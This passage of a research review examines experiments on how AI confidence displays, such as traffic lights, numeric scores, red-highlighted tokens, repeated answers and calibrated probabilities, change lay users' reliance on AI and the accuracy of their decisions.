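*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared colors with numbers directly. In the online experiment, 104 people played customer-service workers at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. They read about the product, practiced on two emails and answered four more without help. Then they answered ten emails with help from an AI that ranked eight ready-made replies by how well each seemed to fit.

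Fifty-three people saw a decimal score, such as 0.57, for each suggested reply, and the other 51 saw a traffic light instead. The researchers told everyone that the AI's top suggestion was right 80% of the time. On two of the ten emails, the right reply was ranked second. The display was meant to warn people of this with a yellow light or a score below 0.80 on the top suggestion.

Over all ten emails the groups did almost equally well, with 92% correct for numbers and 91% for colors. They differed on the emails where the researchers say the AI was wrong, but in opposite directions:

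| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Colors | Correct with numbers | Correct with colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| IX | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The cut-off between red and yellow can explain the reversal. On email VI, it fell between the two scores, so the right reply got a red light. People who saw that reply's score, 0.24, could still consider it, but people who saw red may have ruled it out. On email IX, the wrong reply still scored higher, 0.57 to 0.43, but both scores fell in the yellow band, so people who saw colors had to read the two replies to choose between them.

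If this explanation is right, colors worked better on email IX because they hid a misleading difference. If the AI's first choice had been right, the same two yellow lights would have hidden a useful difference. Users can't tell from the display which situation they are in.

The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The AI was wrong on only two emails, the same two for everyone, and one may simply have been harder than the other. Everyone also got the emails in the same order. The paper first identifies the AI's errors as emails IV and IX, but then explains the results for VI and IX. The yellow light at the top of email VI suggests that the correct pair is VI and IX.

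Email IV counts against this explanation. The AI was right about it, yet only 41 of 51 people shown colors answered correctly, compared with 51 of 53 shown numbers. This gap is wider than the one on email VI, and the researchers say they aren't sure what caused it. They compared the groups on nine emails (everyone got the tenth right), and none of the three differences would be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

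Markus and colleagues expected that a simpler display might also make the task less tiring, but people who saw colors reported slightly more effort (32 versus 27 on a 100-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance. Two yellow lights may be more work than two numbers because they leave the choice to the user. Every group had a confidence display, so the experiment can't show whether either format helped. About half of the participants were students, including 40 who studied psychology and had probably taken statistics, so the sample only partly matches the lay user as defined here.

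### Size, saturation and transparency

A display can avoid cut-offs by varying a mark smoothly, for example from pale to vivid. In *Trusting AI*, Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025) tested three such cues on 147 people, most recruited through a website for paid tasks. Most had a university degree, but the tasks in the study needed no special knowledge.

Participants looked at still scenes from three computer games and chose their next move. They saw each scene first with a two-level prediction, such as one showing only a likely path, and then with finer levels of confidence. In Pac-Man, thicker arrows marked the paths a ghost was more likely to take. In a soccer game, brighter greens marked better places to aim a penalty kick. In Minesweeper, fainter squares meant the AI was less sure whether they hid a mine.

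| Cue | Game | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Pac-Man | 24% |
| Color saturation | Soccer | 56% |
| Transparency | Minesweeper | 11% |

Color saturation seems to have had a much stronger effect than transparency here, but each cue appeared in only one game. Soccer players chose among six targets, while Minesweeper players only judged whether one square was safe, so people had more ways to change their minds in soccer. People also always saw the detailed version second, so some might have changed their move just because they looked at the same scene again.

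Reyes and colleagues found that size raised trust in the AI more than transparency did, while participants rated saturation as more intuitive than size and preferred it. The choice of game could also have affected the trust ratings. The experiment didn't measure whether the new moves were better than the old ones, and it couldn't have tested calibration because people had made up the "AI" predictions.

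Smooth shading can also bias readers. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) followed up an experiment in which people underestimated wildfire risk when a map used transparency to show risk levels. Its results support a "dark-is-more" bias, in which people take darker areas to mean more of whatever the map shows. If an AI display uses darker shading to show more doubt, users could therefore read it backwards, as more confidence, much like the lengthening red bar in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

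### The colored answer check in Gemini

The best-known colors on chatbot replies had nothing to do with the model's confidence. In September 2023 Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, a button that compared the statements in a reply with content on the web. According to a 2024 help page from Google, the colors had these meanings:

| Highlight | What Google Search had found |
|---|---|
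| Green | Content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Content that was probably different, or nothing relevant |
| None | Too little information to judge, or the statement wasn't meant as a fact |

A popular myth could therefore turn green because many websites repeat it, and a true but obscure fact could turn orange because no website mentions it. Orange was particularly hard to interpret because it could mean either that the search found contradicting content or that it found nothing. Even for green text, Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned that the content found might contradict the reply or be inaccurate.

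These highlights show the result of a search, not the model's confidence, so the model could have been almost certain of a statement that the search marked orange. They are easy to mistake for a traffic-light display of confidence. Even Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, an entry in a library of examples for designers, describes them as a visual expression of uncertainty.

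Google may have since dropped the feature. In October 2026 its help page, now called *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described links to sources but no longer mentioned a double-check button or colored highlights. Google doesn't seem to have announced its removal, so some users may still have the button.

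## Does it matter to users which kind of confidence they are shown?

Users could not tell from Gemini's green and orange highlights that the colors came from a web search. Other confidence displays also rarely show where the confidence comes from, so users mostly know a method by how it looks on the screen. Stated confidence usually appears as one score for the whole reply. Token probabilities are suited to shading individual words, because each word has its own probability. Sampling produces several answers, which an interface can show side by side or summarize as a count such as "7 of 10 agree".

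Nobody seems to have compared all three sources of confidence with lay users. The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues comes closest. It tested two of the sources and three ways of showing them.

### A score, a diagram or red words

Villavicencio and colleagues divided 192 participants into four groups of 48. Everyone read the same replies from GPT-4o mini and answered yes or no to each medical question. They could open links in the reply or use a search panel next to it.

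One group saw no confidence display, and another saw the model's stated confidence in the whole reply as a red bar. A third group saw the reasoning as a diagram, with the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in others. Each box had a score based on the model's stated confidence in that step. The last group saw words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability. They could point at a word to see its exact probability, or set a threshold so that only the least probable words stayed red.

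| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

(These are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, so the columns don't fit together exactly.)

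Highlighting words in red raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, so a designer who used it to make people more careful would have got the opposite effect. No other display changed agreement significantly.

The extra agreement did not produce more correct answers. Half of the replies were right, and agreement rose by 5.9 points for right replies and 5.6 points for wrong ones, so the expected change in accuracy on these yes-or-no questions is:

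0.5 × 5.9 − 0.5 × 5.6 ≈ 0.15 points

The gain and the loss cancelled almost exactly. The highlights made people accept more replies without helping them choose which to accept.

With one score, agreement was 6.1 points lower for right replies and 3.4 points higher for wrong ones, which accounts for that group's lower accuracy. Chance could explain this, since the researchers found no significant difference between the displays in how well people separated right replies from wrong ones. Even the rise in agreement with highlighted words, which passed the usual 5% test, is not very secure because it was one of many comparisons in the experiment.

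Showing scores on the reasoning steps did not affect agreement with the AI, but people checked its replies less. They clicked a link for 31.8% of replies and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a kind of check. In the survey afterwards, 12 people in this group said they had not verified replies, compared with five who saw one score and four who saw highlighted words.

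The size of the fall in link-clicking is uncertain. When the researchers split this group's clicks by whether the AI was right, they got 11.8% for right replies and 20.4% for wrong ones, which cannot average to 31.8%. The figures for web searches are consistent, at 15.7% for right replies and 33.9% for wrong ones. People who saw the diagram therefore searched less often overall, but more than twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The diagram may have helped them decide which replies to check, though this could have been due to the arguments against the claim rather than the scores.

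Checking less often did not make this group noticeably less accurate, probably because checking helped little. When the AI was wrong, people with no display got about 48% of the questions right, no better than chance. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half of the questions right.

Two of the displays also made people less sure of their own answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.25 with no display, 4.09 with one score and 3.96 with scores on the steps, and both decreases were statistically significant. With highlighted words it was 4.16, not detectably lower than with no display. The people who saw highlights agreed with the AI most often, but they were about as sure of themselves as those who saw no warning. In their comments, some said they used the red words as a guide to what needed checking, and others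 called them "visual noise".

### Why the source remains unclear

The experiment can't establish that token probabilities make people agree with an AI or that stated confidence makes them doubt themselves, because the two displays differed in three ways. The highlighted words differed from the single score in where the numbers came from, how finely they divided the reply, and how they looked. Any of these differences could have raised agreement. For example, most words in a fluent reply have high probabilities, so a reader may see only a few red patches and conclude that the rest is sound. Stated confidence might have the same effect if it were displayed the same way.

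The single score and the scores on reasoning steps are more comparable, since both came from figures the model generated as text. But the researchers adjusted the step scores with a further calculation and showed them in a diagram instead of a bar.

Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level of detail calls for its own method and visual form, and that standardizing these would produce displays no real product would use. That is a fair answer for a designer choosing among whole displays, but a less convincing reason why level of detail, method, and visual form can't be separated. Their own survey of methods mentions that software can show token probabilities for each word, or combine them for each reasoning step or for the whole reply.

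The researchers also compared the scores before the experiment and resolved obvious conflicts, such as a low uncertainty score for a reply whose steps all had high ones. This made the test of detail fairer, but it also reduced the differences between methods. In practice those differences can be large, as with the warfarin answer that could receive anything from 54% to 95%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when one source gives a better warning than another. It also did not include a display based on sampling.

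### When highlights fall on the errors

An older experiment with programmers did keep the appearance and level of detail the same while changing the source of the highlights. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI code model. Every program contained mistakes, and participants had ten minutes to fix each program. One program had no highlights, one highlighted low-probability tokens, and one highlighted tokens that a programmer was likely to change.

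The predicted edits came from nine other programmers who had already corrected the same code. The researchers highlighted a token if it had been edited by at least four of the six people who had worked on that program. They then set the cut-off for token probabilities so that both methods highlighted almost the same amount of text (203 and 205 characters).

| Measure | No highlights | Token probabilities | Predicted edits |
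|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the finished program passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster when highlights showed predicted edits than when they showed token probabilities, and they found the predicted-edit highlights more useful. Their programs also passed more tests with predicted-edit highlights, but with only 30 people, that difference could be due to chance. Token-probability highlights were no better than having no highlights on any measure of performance.

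One of the programs shows why. It was supposed to convert a number to base 7, and its only obvious mistake was an extra "0" at the end of every result. Highlighting based on predicted edits marked only that "0", while highlighting based on token probabilities marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A low probability may just mean that there were several good ways to continue, as with the opening word of the warfarin answer. A new variable's name is an extreme case, since almost any name would work.

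These were not lay users, and the predicted edits had an unfair advantage because they came from people who had fixed the same mistakes. No chatbot could have a record of such fixes for a new question. The comparison still shows how much the source can matter when everything visible stays the same.

Token-probability highlights worked far better in an experiment on shopping. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 Americans to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, and people looked up the measurements with a search tool based on GPT-3. (The work first appeared in July 2023 as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*.)

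One group of participants saw plain replies. A second saw measurements highlighted in red if the token probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green. All three groups did well on the first two choices, where the tool was mostly right. On the third choice, where it tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain replies, 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green.

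The highlights helped because they led people to ask follow-up questions. Nineteen people without highlights began both the second and third choices with a single question comparing the two cars. All 19 got the second choice right and the third wrong, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question on either. Among people who saw highlights and began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up on the second choice and 15 of 31 on the third. So they checked more often on the third choice, where the reply was wrong, as a confidence display should encourage them to do.

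However, the researchers had arranged for the highlights to be reliable by secretly giving the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the third choice. Correct figures therefore tended to have high probabilities and errors low ones, and anyone who asked again could get the correct figure. The result shows that lay users can act on highlights that fall on errors, but not how often a chatbot's token probabilities would pick out errors without this help.

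The highlights also appeared only on the numbers people needed. In the medical experiment, red could appear on any word, including words unrelated to whether the answer was yes or no. Some of this shading probably reflected uncertainty about wording rather than facts. No experiment here tests the effect of that difference alone, but it is a good reason to limit highlights to names, numbers and other checkable claims.

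### Red words or a plain warning?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlights with an alternative that is much easier to implement. Their 400 American participants answered two law school entrance exam questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the law school questions, the researchers chose the advice so that half of it was wrong.

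One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, worded identically every time. A third saw improbable words highlighted in two shades, which a key labeled "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain". The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

The table covers the law school questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

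| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

With highlighted words, people followed wrong advice 18 points less often, but they also followed right advice 14 points less often. Chance could explain the second drop but probably not the first. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice widened only slightly, from 10 points to 14. With the reminder, the gap was 27 points, and no other display significantly improved the balance between the two.

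The reminder didn't indicate which advice was wrong, so it can't have worked as a confidence signal. It may have prompted people to read the argument more critically. The improvement may also have been due to chance, since it was barely statistically significant and did not appear in the bean-counting task. In that task, when the advice would have improved people's estimates, highlights reduced full adoption from 47% to 30%.

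Bo and colleagues also found that, of the three changes, only highlights made the advice seem less accurate. People who saw the highlights became more confident after choosing badly between their own answer and the AI's than after choosing well. A display can therefore lower people's opinion of the AI without making them better at judging a particular reply.

Token-probability highlights increased agreement in the medical experiment but reduced reliance in Bo and colleagues' experiment. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web and had not committed to an answer beforehand. They also saw continuous, adjustable shading, while Bo and colleagues used two fixed shades and reminded people what each meant. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so designers can't assume that highlights will either increase or reduce reliance.

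### Several answers at once

People already do a crude version of sampling when they ask a chatbot the same question again. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed 16 people answering questions with ChatGPT. Some became more confident when it repeated an answer and less confident when it changed one. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer.

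An experiment with 252 American and British adults tested the effect of showing the repeated answers together. Participants first guessed which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three replies, each naming either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany (incorrect). The replies gave similar reasons, so they differed mainly in the country they named.

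Some people's first guess differed from the answer that most of the replies gave. The following table shows how many of them switched to it:

| Replies shown | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three replies, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to switch, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. One participant felt confident because two of the three replies mentioned Germany. This was a fairly reasonable way to decide, since the replies offered little else to go on. But the experimenters had made the majority wrong as often as it was right, so the split gave no information about which country was correct.

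If a chatbot is wrong more often when its answers are split, then accepting 95% of unanimous answers and 70% of split ones would help people avoid some errors. An experiment with one question can't show how many. Unanimous wrong answers would remain a serious problem, because almost everyone accepted them and, as Ding found, models can repeat their errors very consistently.

Conflicting replies also made people rate the AI as less capable. Some thought it had become confused, while others thought its reasoning still seemed sound. The researchers concluded that conflict helped people understand the material, but average comprehension scores were similar with and without it. The benefit appeared only after they adjusted for how many replies were right and which came first, and it was clear for two replies but not for three. Readers may find three similar passages tiring, so an interface that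 displays every sampled reply could easily fail to help them.

Contradictions can also occur within a single reply. In a larger experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 Americans answered yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

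People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanations were consistent and 69.7% when the explanations contradicted themselves. Their accuracy was therefore higher with contradictory explanations (30.3% versus 16.7%), but still much worse than guessing. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the study could not test whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

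A reader who compares the contradictory figures of 213 million and 430 million can work out the answer, whereas a confidence score of "60%" shows only that there may be a problem. Pointing out contradictions could therefore help lay users who have no better answer of their own, but only if they notice the contradictions and can follow the argument.

A short introduction that presents LLMs as machines might make people more alert to inconsistent replies. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched a video about LLMs before using one. They relied less on inconsistent replies than on consistent ones whichever video they saw, and the difference was larger after a video that presented LLMs as machines. However, the videos had little effect on reliance overall.

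Interfaces can also create disagreement on purpose. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) tested showing people an explanation of why a claim is true beside one of why it is false. This reduced over-reliance, but people did not do significantly better than with a search engine. Such a display looks much like two conflicting samples, but it doesn't indicate the model's confidence, because the model generates both explanations regardless of how confident it is. Experiments on sampling need to separate the benefit of seeing another argument from the benefit of learning how often the answers agree.

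None of these experiments showed people only an agreement count, such as "7 of 10 repeated answers agreed." A count would take up less room than several full answers, and users could see where the number comes from. But they might think that the system had consulted ten separate sources, or that the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

### What a clean comparison would need

A clean test would show each kind of confidence in the same two forms, a single score for the reply and shading on each sentence. Either form could be based on token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, or agreement between samples. To shade sentences, software can average the token probabilities in each sentence, ask the model to rate each sentence, or count how many other samples support it. Three sources and two forms make six groups, and a seventh would see no display. Researchers could then measure the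 effects of source and form separately by comparing groups that differ in only one of them.

The scores would also need a common scale. Stated figures cluster near 100%, so a group that saw them might accept more replies just because the numbers were higher. Researchers could prevent this by first calibrating each source on a separate set of questions. Any remaining advantage would come mainly from better discrimination between correct and incorrect replies. A second version with the raw scores would show what users of an uncalibrated product would experience.

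People may respond to how a number is explained as well as to the number itself. To test this, researchers need to show identical scores with different descriptions, such as "the model rates this answer at 80%" and "8 of 10 repeated answers agreed". If they test showing full answers side by side, they also need a comparison group that reads several versions of the same answer. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of reading more text for the effect of seeing disagreement.

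The participants should be lay users who give their own answer before they see the AI's. The AI's errors should occur naturally, and the questions should come from a large pool, since a set of eight can favor one display by chance. Participants should be able to check replies against a useful source. To find out whether highlights direct attention to the errors, researchers could borrow a method from *U-Lens* (2026), a tool for handling uncertainty in long replies. In preparing it, its designers asked 12 people to highlight the passages that seemed uncertain to them and explain why.

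Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70%, it would need about 1,400 answers per group, or 175 people answering eight questions each. Seven groups would require about 1,225 people, more than six times as many as in the medical experiment. The actual number would have to be somewhat higher because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

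## Do confidence displays improve decisions or only change reliance?

In the experiments so far, many displays changed how often people accepted an AI's answers, but few clearly helped them make better decisions. Optimists can attribute this to weak signals or unrealistic tasks, and expect a good display to help people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Skeptics would say that a display only makes people rely on the AI more or less overall. Both expect reliance to change, but they disagree about whether people make more correct decisions with the display than without it. A change in reliance therefore can't show which view is right, and a change in trust ratings is even weaker evidence.

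### Icy roads and icy wings

The best evidence that confidence displays can improve decisions comes from weather forecasts. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. They read a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. Some saw only the temperature, and others also saw a numeric estimate of the uncertainty. People with the estimate salted more often when the roads needed it and less often when they didn't, so the estimate did more than make them cautious.

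The manager can't decide whether to salt from the temperature forecast alone. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and the penalty for not salting when ice forms is $5,000 (invented figures). Salting then saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. A forecast low of 34°F might mean a 10% chance of ice on one night and a 40% chance on another, and the manager should salt only on the second.

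Joslyn and LeClerc also tested plain advice about whether to salt roads. Advice alone did not improve decisions, while advice with the uncertainty estimate worked best. A green mark without a number is a little like advice alone.

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation based on a series of decision tasks, LeClerc (2014) concludes that non-experts consistently made better decisions when given uncertainty estimates, though the best format depended on the situation. The benefit may vary from person to person. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) looked for cognitive and demographic differences between the people who benefit most and least from forecasts that include these estimates.

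Trained pilots also benefited from a confidence display in a 2006 flight-simulator experiment, in which a neural network detected ice on the aircraft and suggested how to respond. Pilots who saw the system's continually updated confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

Confidence displays suit both tasks better than they suit most chatbot questions. The road managers had no forecast of their own to weigh against the official one, and they knew what each mistake would cost. The pilots were experts and could soon tell from the aircraft's behavior if the system had been wrong. A lay user with a medical question usually has a hunch but has little idea how good it is and no quick way to find out.

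### Better-placed reliance without better answers

Zhang and colleagues tested a confidence display on a task where people performed only somewhat worse than the AI. They gave 72 online workers eight facts about an American from the 1994 census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Beside each fact, they showed how many in ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. These figures gave participants some of an expert's background knowledge.

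After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions. Each time, they gave their own answer, chose between it and the AI's, and then learned whether each answer was right. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These figures were well calibrated, and they specified the reference class (similar people), which most percentages on chatbot replies leave out.

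Without the display, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With it, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, as a designer would want. The same happened in a stricter version of the task, in which people had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI before seeing its prediction. Yet the display did not detectably raise the accuracy of their final answers.

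Greater willingness to follow the AI when its confidence was high changed few answers, because those cases were mostly easy for people too and the two seldom disagreed. When the AI's confidence was low, people were also more often wrong. On their own, people were right 65% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so even its low-confidence predictions were, on average, no worse than their own.

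Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling these participants that the AI lacked it. This made no significant difference to how often people switched. The advantage was also small, because leaving out marital status only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83% on a random sample of cases.

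The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points in accuracy. Each half of the sample made 36 × 40 = 1,440 decisions, so the standard error of the difference was at least 1.6 points. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that confidence displays improve decisions, because neither a misleading confidence figure nor a failure to respond to it can explain the lack of a clear gain.

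### Better and worse AIs

A display might improve decisions with one AI and worsen them with another. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, gave each of 135 people one of three image classifiers. One was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Each participant sorted 192 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They learned the right answer after each picture.

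About half of the participants saw only the AI's first choice, marked in green. The others saw all 16 categories in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. The researchers compared the odds of a correct final answer under the two displays, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

Showing confidence raised the odds of being right by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no clear difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise have been right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier and 64% with the worst.

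Reliance moved in the opposite direction. Showing confidence lowered the odds that people changed their first answer by 30% with the best classifier and raised them by 56% with the worst. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people using the best classifier could keep their own sound answers when they saw that the AI's confidence was low. The worst classifier also had the worst calibration, so its dark green shades may have led people into mistakes. The experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of calibration, because the three classifiers differed in both.

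The gain with the best classifier supports the view that confidence displays improve decisions, but this evidence is fragile. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which could have helped participants identify a blurred picture even without the shading. Each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 participants. The reported analysis adjusts for how distorted each picture was but apparently not for differences between people, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

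### What 106 experiments can tell us

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

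The researchers then split the results by whether people saw the AI's confidence:

| Comparison | Confidence shown (101 results) | Confidence not shown (269 results) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.12 | −0.29 |

Displays look slightly worse in the first comparison and slightly better in the second, but both differences could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might focus less on confidence and explanations and more on which tasks people and AI do together.

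These numbers give that advice limited support. None of the 370 results compares an AI with a confidence display to an AI without one. Each compares people using an AI with people alone or the AI alone, and the experiments that displayed the AI's confidence differed from the rest in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

One such difference, whether the AI or people were better at the task, could easily outweigh the effect of a display. On average, the human-AI combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better, and better than people alone by 0.46 where people were better. These averages are 1.00 apart, while the results with and without confidence displays differ by only 0.17 on the same measure. If the share of results in which people were better was 17 percentage points higher with confidence displays than without, that alone would produce the 0.17 difference.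 An imbalance in the other direction could equally hide a real benefit.

The comparison also treats all displays alike, whether their figures were well calibrated or nearly useless, and the researchers did not preregister it. Still, it suggests that showing confidence has not brought a benefit large and general enough to stand out despite these differences.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows that the user's own skill matters. People received advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task, sometimes with a description of how accurate it was on that type of item. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task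 are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Lay users, by definition, are more often like the people judging hotel reviews, who were less accurate than the AI.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind this analysis had been able to learn. Only 10 papers included participants who found out the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, so people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI's confidence.

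Compared with the better of the two alone, results averaged 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference was weak overall but stronger among experiments that also explained the AI's answers, where the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues did not estimate how feedback changes the effect of a confidence display, though they think displayed confidence could help people learn when to rely on an AI.

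This re-analysis has the same weakness as the original, because no experiment in the collection varied only the feedback. Feedback is also not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues told people the outcome of every case, and their display still produced no clear gain. People who used the worst image classifier received feedback 192 times, and the confidence display still made them less accurate.

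### A calibrated figure for fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment in this section, run in 2024 with 1,501 American adults in the first stage and 2,000 in the second. Participants read statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true, and used a slider to give the probability that each was true. Anything above 50% counted as an answer of "true". They could follow a link to a Google search or use any other source. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a further $20.

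The AI's figure came from GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it the same way as P(True), then calibrated it against the labels of the roughly 42,000 statements in their collection. A figure near 0% or 100% indicated high confidence, and one near 50% indicated uncertainty. Before starting, participants had to answer questions showing they understood that the figure was calibrated.

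In the first stage, everyone saw the AI's figure. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%), but they were right about different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time by using their own knowledge and searches. When the AI was confident, with a figure below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had agreed with it.

In the second stage, each person judged statements under five arrangements. In some, the AI answered the cases it was confident about, and people judged only the rest.

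| Who answered | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI figure | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI figure | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with having no AI help. This is evidence that AI assistance helps, but it is little evidence about confidence displays, because the experiment lacked the group needed for a fair test, one that saw only the AI's verdict of "true" or "false".

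In the version with three probabilities, people saw 24%, 57% or 81%, each the average for all statements in that band, and did as well as those who saw exact figures. Three well-chosen bands can therefore convey nearly all the useful information. The experiment didn't test colors, because the researchers showed everyone numbers to avoid any effect of wording or appearance.

### Why people fell short of the AI

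People shown a confident figure could have become less accurate because they distrusted the AI, trusted themselves too much or put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues estimated each effect separately.

They first worked out how good people's own evidence was, using the statements that people judged without an AI figure. They then examined how people combined that evidence with the AI's probability. The simplest version of their model uses odds:

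final odds = (AI's odds)^0.8 × (own odds)^1.6

An ideal reader with two independent sources would use an exponent of 1 for both, ignoring that most of the statements were true. The exponent of 0.8 for the AI means people gave it slightly too little weight, and the 1.6 for their own evidence means they gave that far too much.

Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The person's own evidence, judged correctly, points to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. An ideal reader multiplies 4 by 3/7, gets odds of about 1.7, or 63%, and answers "true". With the estimated exponents, the odds are about 0.78, or 44%, and the person answers "false". The person has taken the AI's estimate into account but treated their own weak evidence as strong.

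In a fuller version of the model, correcting the weight people gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave the AI. People's estimates showed the same overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

Experts may make a different mistake. In an earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and others estimated exponents of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the doctors' own evidence, so the doctors judged their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, a more prominent confidence figure might help a doctor more than a lay user, whose main problem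 is overrating their own judgment.

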